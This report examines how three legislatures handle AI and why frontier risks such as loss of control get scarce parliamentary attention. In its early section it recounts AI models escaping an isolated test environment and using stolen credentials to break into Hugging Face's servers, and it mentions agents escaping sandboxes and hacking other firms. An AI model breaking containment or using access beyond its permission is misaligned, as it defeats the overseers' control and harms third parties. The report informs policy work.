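# How Parliaments Scrutinise AI, and Why Attention to Its Gravest Risks Is Scarce

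## What can a legislature do about AI?

A legislature makes laws, approves public spending, and questions the ministers and officials who spend the money. The UK Parliament, the European Parliament and the US Congress have all examined artificial intelligence, with different results. The European Union has a general AI law backed by fines. Britain has no AI-specific law, and Congress has held many hearings without passing a law on the most capable systems.

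A common explanation for the gaps is that legislators lack time and people who understand the subject. Others think legislators are unwilling or divided, or that companies have talked them out of acting. To judge between these explanations, it helps to know what a legislature can do and how much of that affects AI companies.

### Frontier AI and its gravest risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, uses "general-purpose" for systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or operating a computer. "Most capable" is harder to define because the most capable systems keep changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no threshold of training compute,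 the amount of calculation used to train a model. That suits researchers, but lawmakers need a threshold that lets a company tell which side of it the company is on. Under the EU's AI Act, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless its maker can show otherwise.

Advanced AI risks are the severe harms that advanced AI systems might cause or help people cause. Loss of control is the hardest to picture. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising systems that are too fast or opaque to follow, from active loss of control, in which a system undermines supervision.

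A small example of active loss of control occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company had set some of its models to practise advanced hacking, with reduced safeguards, in a supposedly "highly isolated" test environment. The models reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to get information they needed for the task. OpenAI announced the break-in itself and was investigating it, so this was much less serious than a permanent loss of control. But it makes outdated the judgement of Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended in December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks.

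In a large-scale cyberattack, an attacker's AI agent might find the same flaw in the computers of several hundred hospitals and use it before anyone can repair it. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. AI might also help someone make biological weapons, for instance by giving a person with no training expert guidance on laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. It is difficult to assess how far the need for materials and equipment would still stop such a person.

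Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may write rules that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for proof, AI may cause harm first. This is a reason to take a legislature's weaker powers seriously, since members can ask questions and call witnesses to get evidence before they commit to a law.

### Who decides what, in London, Brussels and Washington

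The UK government controls most of the timetable of the elected House of Commons. Any member of either House may introduce a bill, but one without a minister's backing gets very little debating time, and only a minister can ask the Commons to authorise the spending a bill would need. The unelected House of Lords revises bills and can delay them.

The UK Parliament does much of its questioning about AI in select committees, cross-party groups of members that take evidence and publish reports. The Commons has had one for each government department since 1979. According to the Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?*, the House has to amend its standing orders to change the committees when departments change, and in practice the government tables the motion. After ministers created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in early 2023,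 the House turned its Science and Technology Committee into a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which covers AI policy because the department does. The Lords can also appoint a committee for a single subject, as it did for AI in weapon systems.

The European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, cannot introduce bills, as most parliaments can. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Parliament may ask for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Parliament amends the Commission's proposals and must agree on a text with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Leaders of the political groups set the agenda for full sittings, and the groups divide committee seats roughly according to their size. For each proposal, the committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft its position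 and lead the negotiations. Parliament, the Council and the Commission hold the final negotiations in closed meetings called trilogues.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives the dates for one AI proposal. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it went to the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, less than seven months after the proposal. The purpose was to lighten the AI Act's burden on business, so a parliament that passes AI laws quickly is not necessarily making the rules stricter.

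Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, and members introduce thousands, but the majority party's leaders in each chamber largely decide which ones come to a vote. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

Each chamber sets up its own committees, and the majority party takes the chairs and nearly always most of the seats. Committee boundaries are mostly older than the AI industry, so AI can fall to unlikely committees. On 30 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" in the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. One witness was Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable,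 factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### The tools, from strongest to weakest

| Tool | UK Parliament | European Parliament | US Congress | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | Both Houses pass a bill, nearly always one from the government | Parliament and Council agree on a Commission proposal | Both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it | Yes: companies, citizens and the government |
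| Controlling money | The Commons approves what ministers ask for; it can cut or refuse, not add | Parliament and Council adopt the EU's yearly budget together | Agencies can spend only what Congress allows, often with conditions | Yes: the government and its agencies |
| Summoning witnesses | Select committees can order people to attend but have little means of punishing a refusal | Committees invite; they cannot compel a company to come | Committees can issue subpoenas, and defying one is a crime | US: yes. UK: on paper. EU: no |
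| Committee reports | Recommendations, to which ministers by convention reply within about two months | Reports that can lead to resolutions asking the Commission to act | Reports on bills and on investigations | No |
| Questions, debates and letters | Ministers answer in person and in writing | The Commission must answer members' questions | Members question witnesses at hearings and write letters | No; at most someone has to reply |

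The AI Act illustrates the top row. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it may now demand documents, get access to a model in order to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The companies' duties cover much the same risks as those described above. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address.

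A legislature's control of public money directly affects the government and its agencies, but affects companies only indirectly. A legislature can withhold funding from a programme without repealing any law, and the US Congress can also specify in a funding bill what an agency must do with the money.

The power to call witnesses varies most between the three. An American who ignores a congressional subpoena risks prison, although the Justice Department, part of the executive, decides whether to prosecute. British select committees can formally order a person to attend, and the Commons can hold that person in contempt, but it has not fined anyone since the seventeenth century. When the political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to give evidence to a committee in 2018, the House admonished him, and a few months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser. Most witnesses come anyway because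 refusing looks bad, but a company that doesn't care about its reputation in the country has less reason to.

In Congress, the majority holds most of the power to compel answers, so members of the minority often write letters instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI agents*, reported in August that 51 Democrats, then the minority in the House, had signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other firms. The Democrats also called for hearings. Senator Hawley's hearing came about seven weeks later, but it was in the Senate and under a Republican chairman, so the letters may have had little influence on it.

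Debates put even less pressure on ministers. The House of Lords Library wrote its briefing because Lord Fairfax of Cameron had tabled a question about what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. A debate of that kind lasts about an hour and ends with a minister's reply, without a vote or any new legal duty for the minister.

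### The testing bodies

Legislators cannot test an AI model themselves, so they rely heavily on three government bodies that can.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's science department. It tests leading AI models, some before release, but has no regulatory powers. The previous government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. After its name changed in 2025, the minister responsible told the UK Parliament in a written statement that its staff concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and leave bias and free speech to others.

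The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is the only one of the three that can order a company to do something.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description, published under that name, gives priority to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not list loss of control among them.

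All three belong to the executive, and legislators have no automatic right to their findings. In June 2026 the press reported that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials, praising the centre's work on Chinese models and asking them to let it publish "to the extent possible". The officials were free to ignore him. Congress could have made the request binding by attaching it to NIST's funding, but that would have taken a majority in both chambers. NIST later published a notice on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, so publication either continued or resumed. It is not known whether the letter played any part in that.

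### Attention, scrutiny and legislation

Discussions of "what Parliament is doing about AI" tend to conflate attention, scrutiny and legislation. Attention is the time a legislature spends on a subject in full sittings, committees and staff work. Scrutiny is the questioning, examination and reporting that members do on the conduct of governments and companies, whether or not a law follows. Legislation imposes or removes duties. Attention is the easiest to count, which is probably why people quote it so often, but it is a poor guide to the other two.

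Suppose a parliament holds four 90-minute debates on AI in a year, and one of its committees runs an inquiry with nine two-hour evidence sessions. That comes to 24 hours, excluding staff work. The debates are mostly speeches in which members say that AI brings opportunities and risks and the minister agrees. Nobody asks a question that needs a specific answer. The committee does better. In its fifth session, a company's head of policy admits that the firm released a model before finishing its biological safety tests. The committee publishes the admission with forty recommendations. The government welcomes the report, accepts twenty-five of them "in principle" and promises a consultation.

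A parliament can spend a year giving AI plenty of attention and some real scrutiny without imposing a duty on anyone. On 31 December, a company would still be free to release its next model with the tests unfinished and without telling anyone, just as it was on 1 January.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose that late one evening the same members add a clause to a bill about electricity grids, requiring any company that trains a large AI model to report a security breach to the government within three days. They debate it for ten minutes and hardly anyone outside the chamber notices, but companies covered by it have to hire somebody to comply.

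## Why is a legislature's attention scarce, and who decides where it goes?

The clause about electricity grids needed only ten minutes of debate, but someone first had to bring it before the House. Thousands of subjects compete for a place there, and most never get one. Political scientists have three well-known ideas about which subjects succeed, and each leads to a different expectation about a danger that has hardly hurt anyone yet.

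### Simon on the cost of reading

In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up attention, much as a growing number of rabbits uses up a supply of lettuce. "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", he wrote, so somebody has to ration that attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length.

Simon added that information takes more effort from the reader than from the sender. Suppose a campaign group emails a long report on AI risk to all 650 members of the House of Commons. Sending it takes almost no effort, but if every member spent six hours reading it, that would come to 3,900 hours, about three times as long as the Commons sits in an ordinary year. For the same reason, Simon thought that a new office helps an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A unit that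 reads forty papers on AI saves attention if it gives a committee chair one page, but uses up more if it publishes a forty-first paper instead.

On this account, a risk without victims gets little attention because it takes a long time to understand. An MP can grasp a hospital closure at once, but understanding loss of control over AI takes an afternoon of reading, and the experts still disagree about it. Simon also passed on his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", and a busy legislator who applies it to everyone with an urgent warning will put off most warnings. This rule works well as long as waiting does little harm.

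Scarce attention explains why a legislature must neglect some subjects, but not which ones it neglects. The Commons debates a Finance Bill every year, although tax law is at least as hard to follow as AI safety. A legislature can also split into committees and read forty papers at once, which a single reader can't do.

### Baumgartner and Jones on the bottleneck

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of government on Simon's idea. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), governments cope with thousands of issues by leaving each to a small community of specialists: officials, committee members and interest groups. These communities work in parallel and mostly make small adjustments. Congress as a whole and the president can deal with only one or a few big issues at a time. An issue normally has to move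 beyond its specialists and get attention at that level before policy changes much.

Most issues stay under specialists' control because the specialists share a flattering picture of their subject and outsiders don't care enough to dispute it. Civil nuclear power was like this while Americans associated it with progress and expertise. The specialists began to lose control when opponents got people to associate it with danger and environmental damage. Attention can then build on itself, as newspapers cover the subject, politicians hold hearings because of the coverage, and newspapers cover the hearings.

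Baumgartner and colleagues give crime in the United States as an example. The federal government did little about it before the late 1960s. Then press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together, and specialists again handled the issue. Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell which of the three had caused the others to rise.

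They call this pattern of long quiet and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium", a term from palaeontology, and they tested it on budgets. If a government adjusted its spending smoothly to circumstances, the yearly percentage changes should form a bell curve. In sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, they found far more tiny changes than in a bell curve, fewer moderate changes, and more huge ones.

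A crowded agenda makes it hard to predict when a warning will lead to action. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out in *The Politics of Attention* that work on one problem leaves less room for others, so a warning that would lead to action in a quiet month may lead to nothing in a busy one. Decision-makers often ignore a change until it is severe, or until someone with an interest in it draws attention to it. They can also overreact to a weak signal, and Jones and Baumgartner give the example of the invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction.

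The theory suggests that specialists (in Britain, roughly AISI, the science department and one select committee) will handle the gravest AI risks for years, until some event sets off a rush to legislate. Laws made in a rush may be too strict or address the wrong problem. There may also be no law at all, because reform is often blunted even after an issue reaches the top of the agenda, as Baumgartner and colleagues note.

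This theory is consistent with Parliament ignoring a subject for ten years and with that subject dominating its agenda tomorrow, which is a serious weakness for anyone interested in one particular subject. Baumgartner and colleagues more or less concede this. They think it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace the exact causes of every budget change, so they predict only the overall distribution of changes.

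Researchers also disagree about what produces the bursts. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *Why are policy agendas punctuated?* used Belgian data from the 1990s to compare friction, in which barriers hold a subject back until the pressure breaks through, with imitation, in which politicians and journalists copy one another. It found evidence of both. The difference matters because extra debating time should reduce friction, while one well-covered story might do more to start people copying.

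### McCubbins and Schwartz on alarms

In the 1970s many scholars complained that Congress neglected its duty to oversee government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that these scholars were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. The critics wanted "police patrol" oversight, in which members pick some of an agency's work on their own initiative and inspect it for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress makes rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because answering a complaint earns a constituent's gratitude, while patrols take hours on matters that nobody is upset about and earn no thanks.

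After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, for example, a House committee investigated (MacDonald and McGrath 2016). Congress has "largely gotten out of the business" of patrols as the parties have moved apart, according to Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office*, a proposal from about 2017.

Of the three theories, this one is the most discouraging about a risk that has no victims yet, because nobody is there to raise the alarm. A person whom a terrorist might poison in 2029 with an AI system's help does not know to write to her senator in 2026. The people who know most about the danger work for the companies that would have to answer the complaint. Congress can make drilling safer after an oil spill, but after a permanent loss of control over AI it would be too late to fix the rules.

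Small accidents may alert legislators early, though. After the break-in at Hugging Face, House Democrats sent letters within weeks and Senator Hawley held a hearing by the end of September, but these responses depended on OpenAI announcing the break-in.

Legislators also have to decide which alarms to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argued in *Learning from Oversight* that a legislator who cannot check a complaint learns from it only if she has some reason to trust the person making it, for instance because that person would be worse off for raising a false alarm. Those who raise alarms about AI include rival companies, campaigners and former employees, and a senator without technical staff will struggle to judge which of them to trust.

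It is also unclear how much this oversight achieves. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes the debate over whether Congress controls its agencies as unresolved after decades of research. Congress also can't cut an AI developer's budget the way it can cut an agency's.

### Who controls the hours in the Commons

The government mostly decides how the UK House of Commons spends its time. Hansard Society's *Why are Private Members' Bills debated on a Friday?* (2022) quotes the standing order, under which "Government business shall have precedence at every sitting", apart from listed exceptions. According to the UK Government's *Guide to Parliamentary Work*, the government also sets the calendar of sitting days and proposes the thirteen Fridays on which the House considers private members' bills. Members enter a ballot for the right to use those Fridays, and the government can postpone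 the ballot. In July 2024 the House agreed, without debate, to a motion that postponed it until September, as Parallel Parliament's *Monday 22nd July 2024* (2024) records.

The week of 23 February 2026 shows how much time is left. In Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House Debate* (2026), the minister in charge of the timetable announced two government bills for Monday, one on help for industry and one on ending the two-child limit in a welfare benefit. The Liberal Democrats had Tuesday for their own motion. The Budget charter and Ukraine filled the middle of the week, and backbenchers had Thursday.

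The House of Commons usually holds backbench debates on Thursdays, when many members leave for their constituencies in the afternoon. The standing orders give backbenchers 35 days a session, at least 27 of them in the main Chamber (UK Parliament, 2022), and a committee of backbenchers picks the subjects. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 18th December 2025* (2025), a member speaking for the committee asked for time earlier in the week and complained that members now vote less. In 2010–12, 63 percent of the committee's debates in the Chamber were on motions that could be put to a vote, compared with only 25 percent in the last two years. Even when passed, such motions do not bind the government. The member also wanted ministers to report back on passed motions, but the government replied that the closing speech of the debate was the best place for ministers to give their position.

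### A session in hours

The table uses the 2016–17 session because UK Parliament gives its exact length, which was 142 days, or 1,068 hours and 34 minutes. It combines that figure with the backbench quotas. It assumes that a backbench Thursday has about five hours left for debate after questions and ministers' statements, which is a generous estimate.

| Chamber time, 2016–17 | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
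| Fridays for private members' bills (13 × 5 hours) | 65 | 6% |
| Backbench days (27 × about 5 hours) | 135 | 13% |
| Everything else | 869 | 81% |

"Everything else" includes some time that isn't the government's, such as opposition days, question times and the half-hour debate that one backbencher gets at the end of each day. Even so, backbenchers as a group choose the subject for less than a fifth of the session. Their share was smaller in the early 1980s, when private members' bills and motions together took up 8 to 10 percent of Commons hours, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1985).

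If backbenchers shared their 135 hours equally among about two dozen government departments, the science department would get about five and a half hours, enough for two debates. That department is responsible for research funding, broadband, space and online safety as well as AI. If AI got one of the two debates, it would have two and a half hours, or 0.2 percent of the session. Members would also want to talk about jobs, copyright, deepfakes and schools in that time, so loss of control might get twenty minutes.

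On 19 November 2026, a general debate on the emerging risks of advanced AI shared the day's backbench time with a debate on International Men's Day (UK Parliament, *Next week in the House of Commons*, 2026).

The quotas are per session, and the government decides how long a session lasts. The House of Lords Library counts 280 Commons sitting days in the session that ran from July 2024 to April 2026. At the 2016–17 average of seven and a half hours a day, that is about 2,100 hours, and the same 200 backbench hours would be under 10 percent of it. The House can add Fridays, but only on a government motion, as the then Leader of the House, Penny Mordaunt, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2024). The opposition parties have the same problem with their twenty days a session. In late February 2026, more than nineteen months into the session, they had reached the eighteenth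 day. Lord Grocott, a Labour peer, objected to long sessions on these grounds in 2011, when a different government was extending one.

The Commons does not always fill its time. The Financial Times found that the average sitting day in the session that began in November 2023 lasted 7 hours and 9 minutes, the shortest since 1997. One day the House went home at 3.53 pm, and on another it spent almost five hours on a general debate about farming. According to The Press and Journal, the government of the day said that early finishes suggested either support for its plans or an ineffective opposition. In *Chris Suggests Way To Ensure Better Use Of Time In The House*, Chope, then a backbencher, complained that the Commons had lost 7 hours and 47 minutes out of 24 in three days, while ministers kept refusing debates for lack of time. In weeks like that, backbenchers are limited more by the need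 for permission to hold debates than by a shortage of hours. Chope wanted the House to let members fill the gaps with extra short debates.

Chamber hours are also only part of Parliament's time. The UK Parliament's *House of Commons Sessional Diary*, the official record of how the House spends its time, does not cover select committees. These can meet while the Chamber is sitting, so their work on AI does not have to wait for Chamber time.

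### Strasbourg and Brussels

The European Parliament meets in full session in Strasbourg twelve times a year, usually from Monday to Thursday, and holds a few shorter sessions in Brussels. Together these take up fewer than sixty days. Its calendar sets aside other weeks for committees, for political groups to settle their positions, and for members to work in their home countries.

The group leaders who set the agenda also divide the speaking time, largely by group size. Many speeches last one minute, so an hour's debate has room for perhaps fifty of the 720 members, and nobody can question a Commissioner at length. Members do the detailed work in committee weeks, when a committee typically meets for a day or two.

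The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws gives it considerable control over how members spend that time. When a proposal arrives, a committee starts work on it, even if its members think another subject is more urgent. Subjects without a proposal have to compete for the limited number of reports a committee may write on its own initiative. So advanced AI gets committee time in Brussels mainly when the Commission wants to change the rules on it, and in 2025 and 2026 the Commission wanted to lighten them.

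### The floor of Congress

The Speaker of the US House of Representatives, advised by a non-partisan official, refers each new bill to every committee whose subjects it touches, and the chair of each committee decides whether to act on it. Most bills get no further than committee. An AI bill can easily touch commerce, science, the courts and national security, so several chairs can delay it by not acting.

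If a bill gets out of committee and the majority's leaders let it onto the floor (the full chamber), the Rules Committee sets the terms for considering it, often allowing one hour of general debate. The majority has nine of that committee's thirteen seats. Uncontroversial bills can take a quicker route, which allows forty minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. Members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a petition. This rarely works, but it did in November 2025, for a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

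In the US Senate, any member can slow a bill down. After each successful vote to end debate, opponents can insist on up to thirty more hours, and a contested bill often needs two such votes, one before the Senate takes it up and one before it votes on passage. Together these could take sixty hours, or seven and a half eight-hour days. A majority leader who also has a budget to pass and hundreds of presidential nominees to confirm will give that much time only to a high-priority bill.

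Leaders can also stop a chamber from voting at all. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson kept the House away from Washington for nearly eight weeks, and it held no votes in that time.

### What else was on the agenda

Congress spent much of 2025 on a single tax and spending law, which the president signed on 4 July, and then on the government shutdown. The Senate also voted in June on whether to limit the president's power to strike Iran. In 2026 members were campaigning for the November elections. The European Parliament dealt with the EU's next seven-year budget, support for Ukraine and, in 2025 alone, three motions to dismiss the Commission.

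TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2025)* (2025) lists 997 decisions for the year, including some on the Finance Bill. Government bills also wait. In Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) for 8 July, members asked what had happened to the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill, which deals with killings from decades ago, and one put the latest wait at nine months.

Even when one subject dominates a session, a parliament still has time for others. MPs spent most of their time in the 2017–19 session on business other than Brexit, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and Parliament relations deteriorating due to Brexit and minority government*.

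A House sometimes makes more time by adding sitting days. In November 2025 the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, a private member's bill to legalise assisted dying, got eight extra sittings for its committee stage in the House of Lords. The Lords has no limit on the number of Fridays it can sit. According to the House of Lords Library, it sat on 40 Fridays in the 2024–26 session, against an average of 13 in the previous ten sessions. Parallel Parliament's *Times of Sittings* (2026) puts the average cost of a Friday at £84,248 in members' allowances, so the 27 additional Fridays cost about £2.3 million.

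## How much attention does AI get, and how much of it goes to the gravest risks?

An equal share of the backbenchers' hours would give AI about two and a half hours of a Commons session, but members may in practice talk about it far more or far less. Several groups of researchers have counted what legislators say and write, and AI as a whole makes up a small but growing share of it. The evidence on AI's gravest risks is much weaker, because hardly anyone has counted them separately.

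### Speeches in 33 parliaments

The largest count, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the British and American ones, between January 2023 and April 2026. It includes only debates in the main chamber of the lower house, or the only house where there is just one, and excludes procedural remarks.

To find out how parties argue about AI and jobs, they first used word lists in many languages to pick out 19,411 speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technology. They made the lists broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any the lists had missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, then read every speech in its original language, without being told the speaker's party, and judged that 5,317 linked AI to work.

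To check the model, a human coder judged 538 speeches, and the model's classifications matched the coder's on 97.8 percent of them. Chueri and Törnberg also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.947. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, kappa between the model and a second human coder was lower, at 0.679, but still respectable.

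The last two rows of this table come from multiplying out the shares in the first two.

| Share of speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All speeches that mention AI | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| AI speeches that link AI to work | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| All speeches that link AI to work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| All speeches that mention AI but not its effects on work | 0.87% | 1.13% |

The share of speeches that discuss AI and work tripled, from about one in 520 to one in 175. That increase accounts for three fifths of the rise in talk about AI, so most of parliaments' extra attention went to jobs, skills and productivity.

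The 1.70 percent is probably too high, because it includes speeches about older kinds of automation and speeches that name AI once in a list. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers for AI and found 318 articles, of which they judged only 74 to be really about it. The share of speeches really about AI must be higher than that, since AI and work alone accounted for a third of those in 2026. Even at face value, 1.70 percent of the 1,068 hours in the 2016–17 Commons session is only about 18 hours.

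Chueri and Törnberg also sorted what speakers wanted to do about AI and work. Helping people adopt AI and investing in it made up 55.2 percent of the responses, regulating or restricting it 21.8 percent, training workers 20.6 percent, and compensating those who lose out 2.3 percent. The biggest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media.

Governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption and investment, while opposition parties were more likely to present it as a threat and to favour regulation. The gap remains after allowing for party family, country and year, but ideology matters more. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view presented AI as a threat to work, while parties of the right presented it as an opportunity in at least eight in ten. Chueri and Törnberg don't claim that taking office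 changes a party's views on AI. Still, where the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, as in Britain, it is likely to be keener on adoption than the members who have to ask it for time.

The study does not measure attention to loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it does give a rough upper limit for loss of control. Hardly anyone can discuss loss of control over AI without mentioning AI, so such speeches can't have made up much more than 1.70 percent of the total in early 2026. That figure also includes speeches about AI and copyright, deepfakes, schools, hospitals and jobs. It covers only the chambers in the sample, which leaves out committees, upper houses and the European Parliament.

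### Reports by American state committees

A July 2026 study did count something close to loss of control, though in written reports. By the time of the research, 31 US states had set up a committee or task force on AI, and 18 had published a report. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 for *Regulating AI*. The reports ran from 5 to 100 pages, most dated from 2024, and some came from governors' task forces. The researchers checked them against the 24 types of risk in the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents, and counted a risk as present if a report mentioned it at all.

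| Type of risk | State reports (of 18) | Research documents (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 0 | 48% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 57% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 1 | 33% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 2 | 25% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 9 | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 9 | 33% |

For cyberattacks and weapons, the paper gives 13 percent of reports in its text but 16 percent in its table. The table is probably right, because three reports out of 18 is 16.7 percent and no whole number out of 18 gives 13 percent.

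Migineishvili and colleagues used a chi-squared test to see whether the reports and the research spread their mentions over the 24 types in the same way. For each type, the test squares the gap between the observed and expected number of mentions, then divides by the expected number. The results added up to 40.04. If the two distributions were the same, a total at least that large would arise by chance about 1.5 percent of the time (p = 0.015).

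That result is less solid than it looks. The test assumes that every mention is independent, but one report can supply a dozen. It also covers the whole pattern, so it can't show which risks drove the difference. To find those, Migineishvili and colleagues used a lenient cutoff of 1.28 instead of the usual 1.96. Still, a cruder check suggests that the zero isn't due to chance. If each report had a 48 percent chance of mentioning AI with conflicting goals, the chance that all 18 would leave it out would be 0.52 to the power of 18, or less than one in 100,000.

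So chance does not explain the silence, but the 48 percent is a demanding standard because the repository draws on documents written to classify AI risks. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Eleven of the state committees set out to promote economic growth and ten to improve government services. A committee studying whether chatbots can answer questions about driving licences has no particular reason to discuss AI that resists its makers.

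A state can also act on a danger that its committee left out, as California did after the 2023 report in the sample. According to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom warned in June 2025 of "irreversible harms", including biological and nuclear misuse. That September he signed a law requiring developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

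### Mentions, witnesses and laws

The AI Index has the widest count of AI mentions in legislatures. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) reports 1,889 mentions in the proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3 percent from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 figure. These are the latest figures because the 2026 edition focuses on witnesses and laws.

The absolute number of mentions means little. It works out at 25 per country in a year, while Chueri and Törnberg found about 5,800 AI speeches a year in fewer than half as many countries. The two counts evidently use different units and search terms, but both move in the same direction.

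Witnesses are a better measure of effort, since a committee has to choose and question each one. Stanford HAI counts 5 witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The number fell in 2024 and recovered to 102 in 2025. Over the whole period, general AI governance drew the most witnesses (113), followed by national security and defence (74). None of the twelve subject categories is loss of control, so witnesses who discussed it would probably be counted under general governance, together with those who never mentioned it.

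Government's share of witnesses fell from 35 percent in the 2017–18 Congress to 10 percent in the current one, while industry's rose from 13 to 37 percent. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, also found that participants in one series of Senate hearings came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

The United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20 by Stanford HAI's count. One criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, but none regulates frontier AI. US states passed 150 AI laws in 2025 alone, up from fewer than ten in 2020. These include a Montana law that protects people's right to use computing power and limits how far the state may restrict it. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not show how significant they are.

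### Superintelligence in the record

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, is mentioned in congressional hearings or in Hansard, the UK Parliament's official transcript. There are only scattered dated entries and one rough survey.

The House of Lords discussed superintelligent AI three times in nine days at the start of 2026. It was the title of an oral question on 26 January (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a short debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament). On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive, and Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). Chueri and Törnberg's data exclude these discussions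 because the Lords is an upper house.

Lord Hunt began by thanking ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. ControlAI (2026) takes credit for two Lords debates and reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. A cluster of mentions might therefore reflect general worry among peers or one well-organised campaign, and the count alone would not show which.

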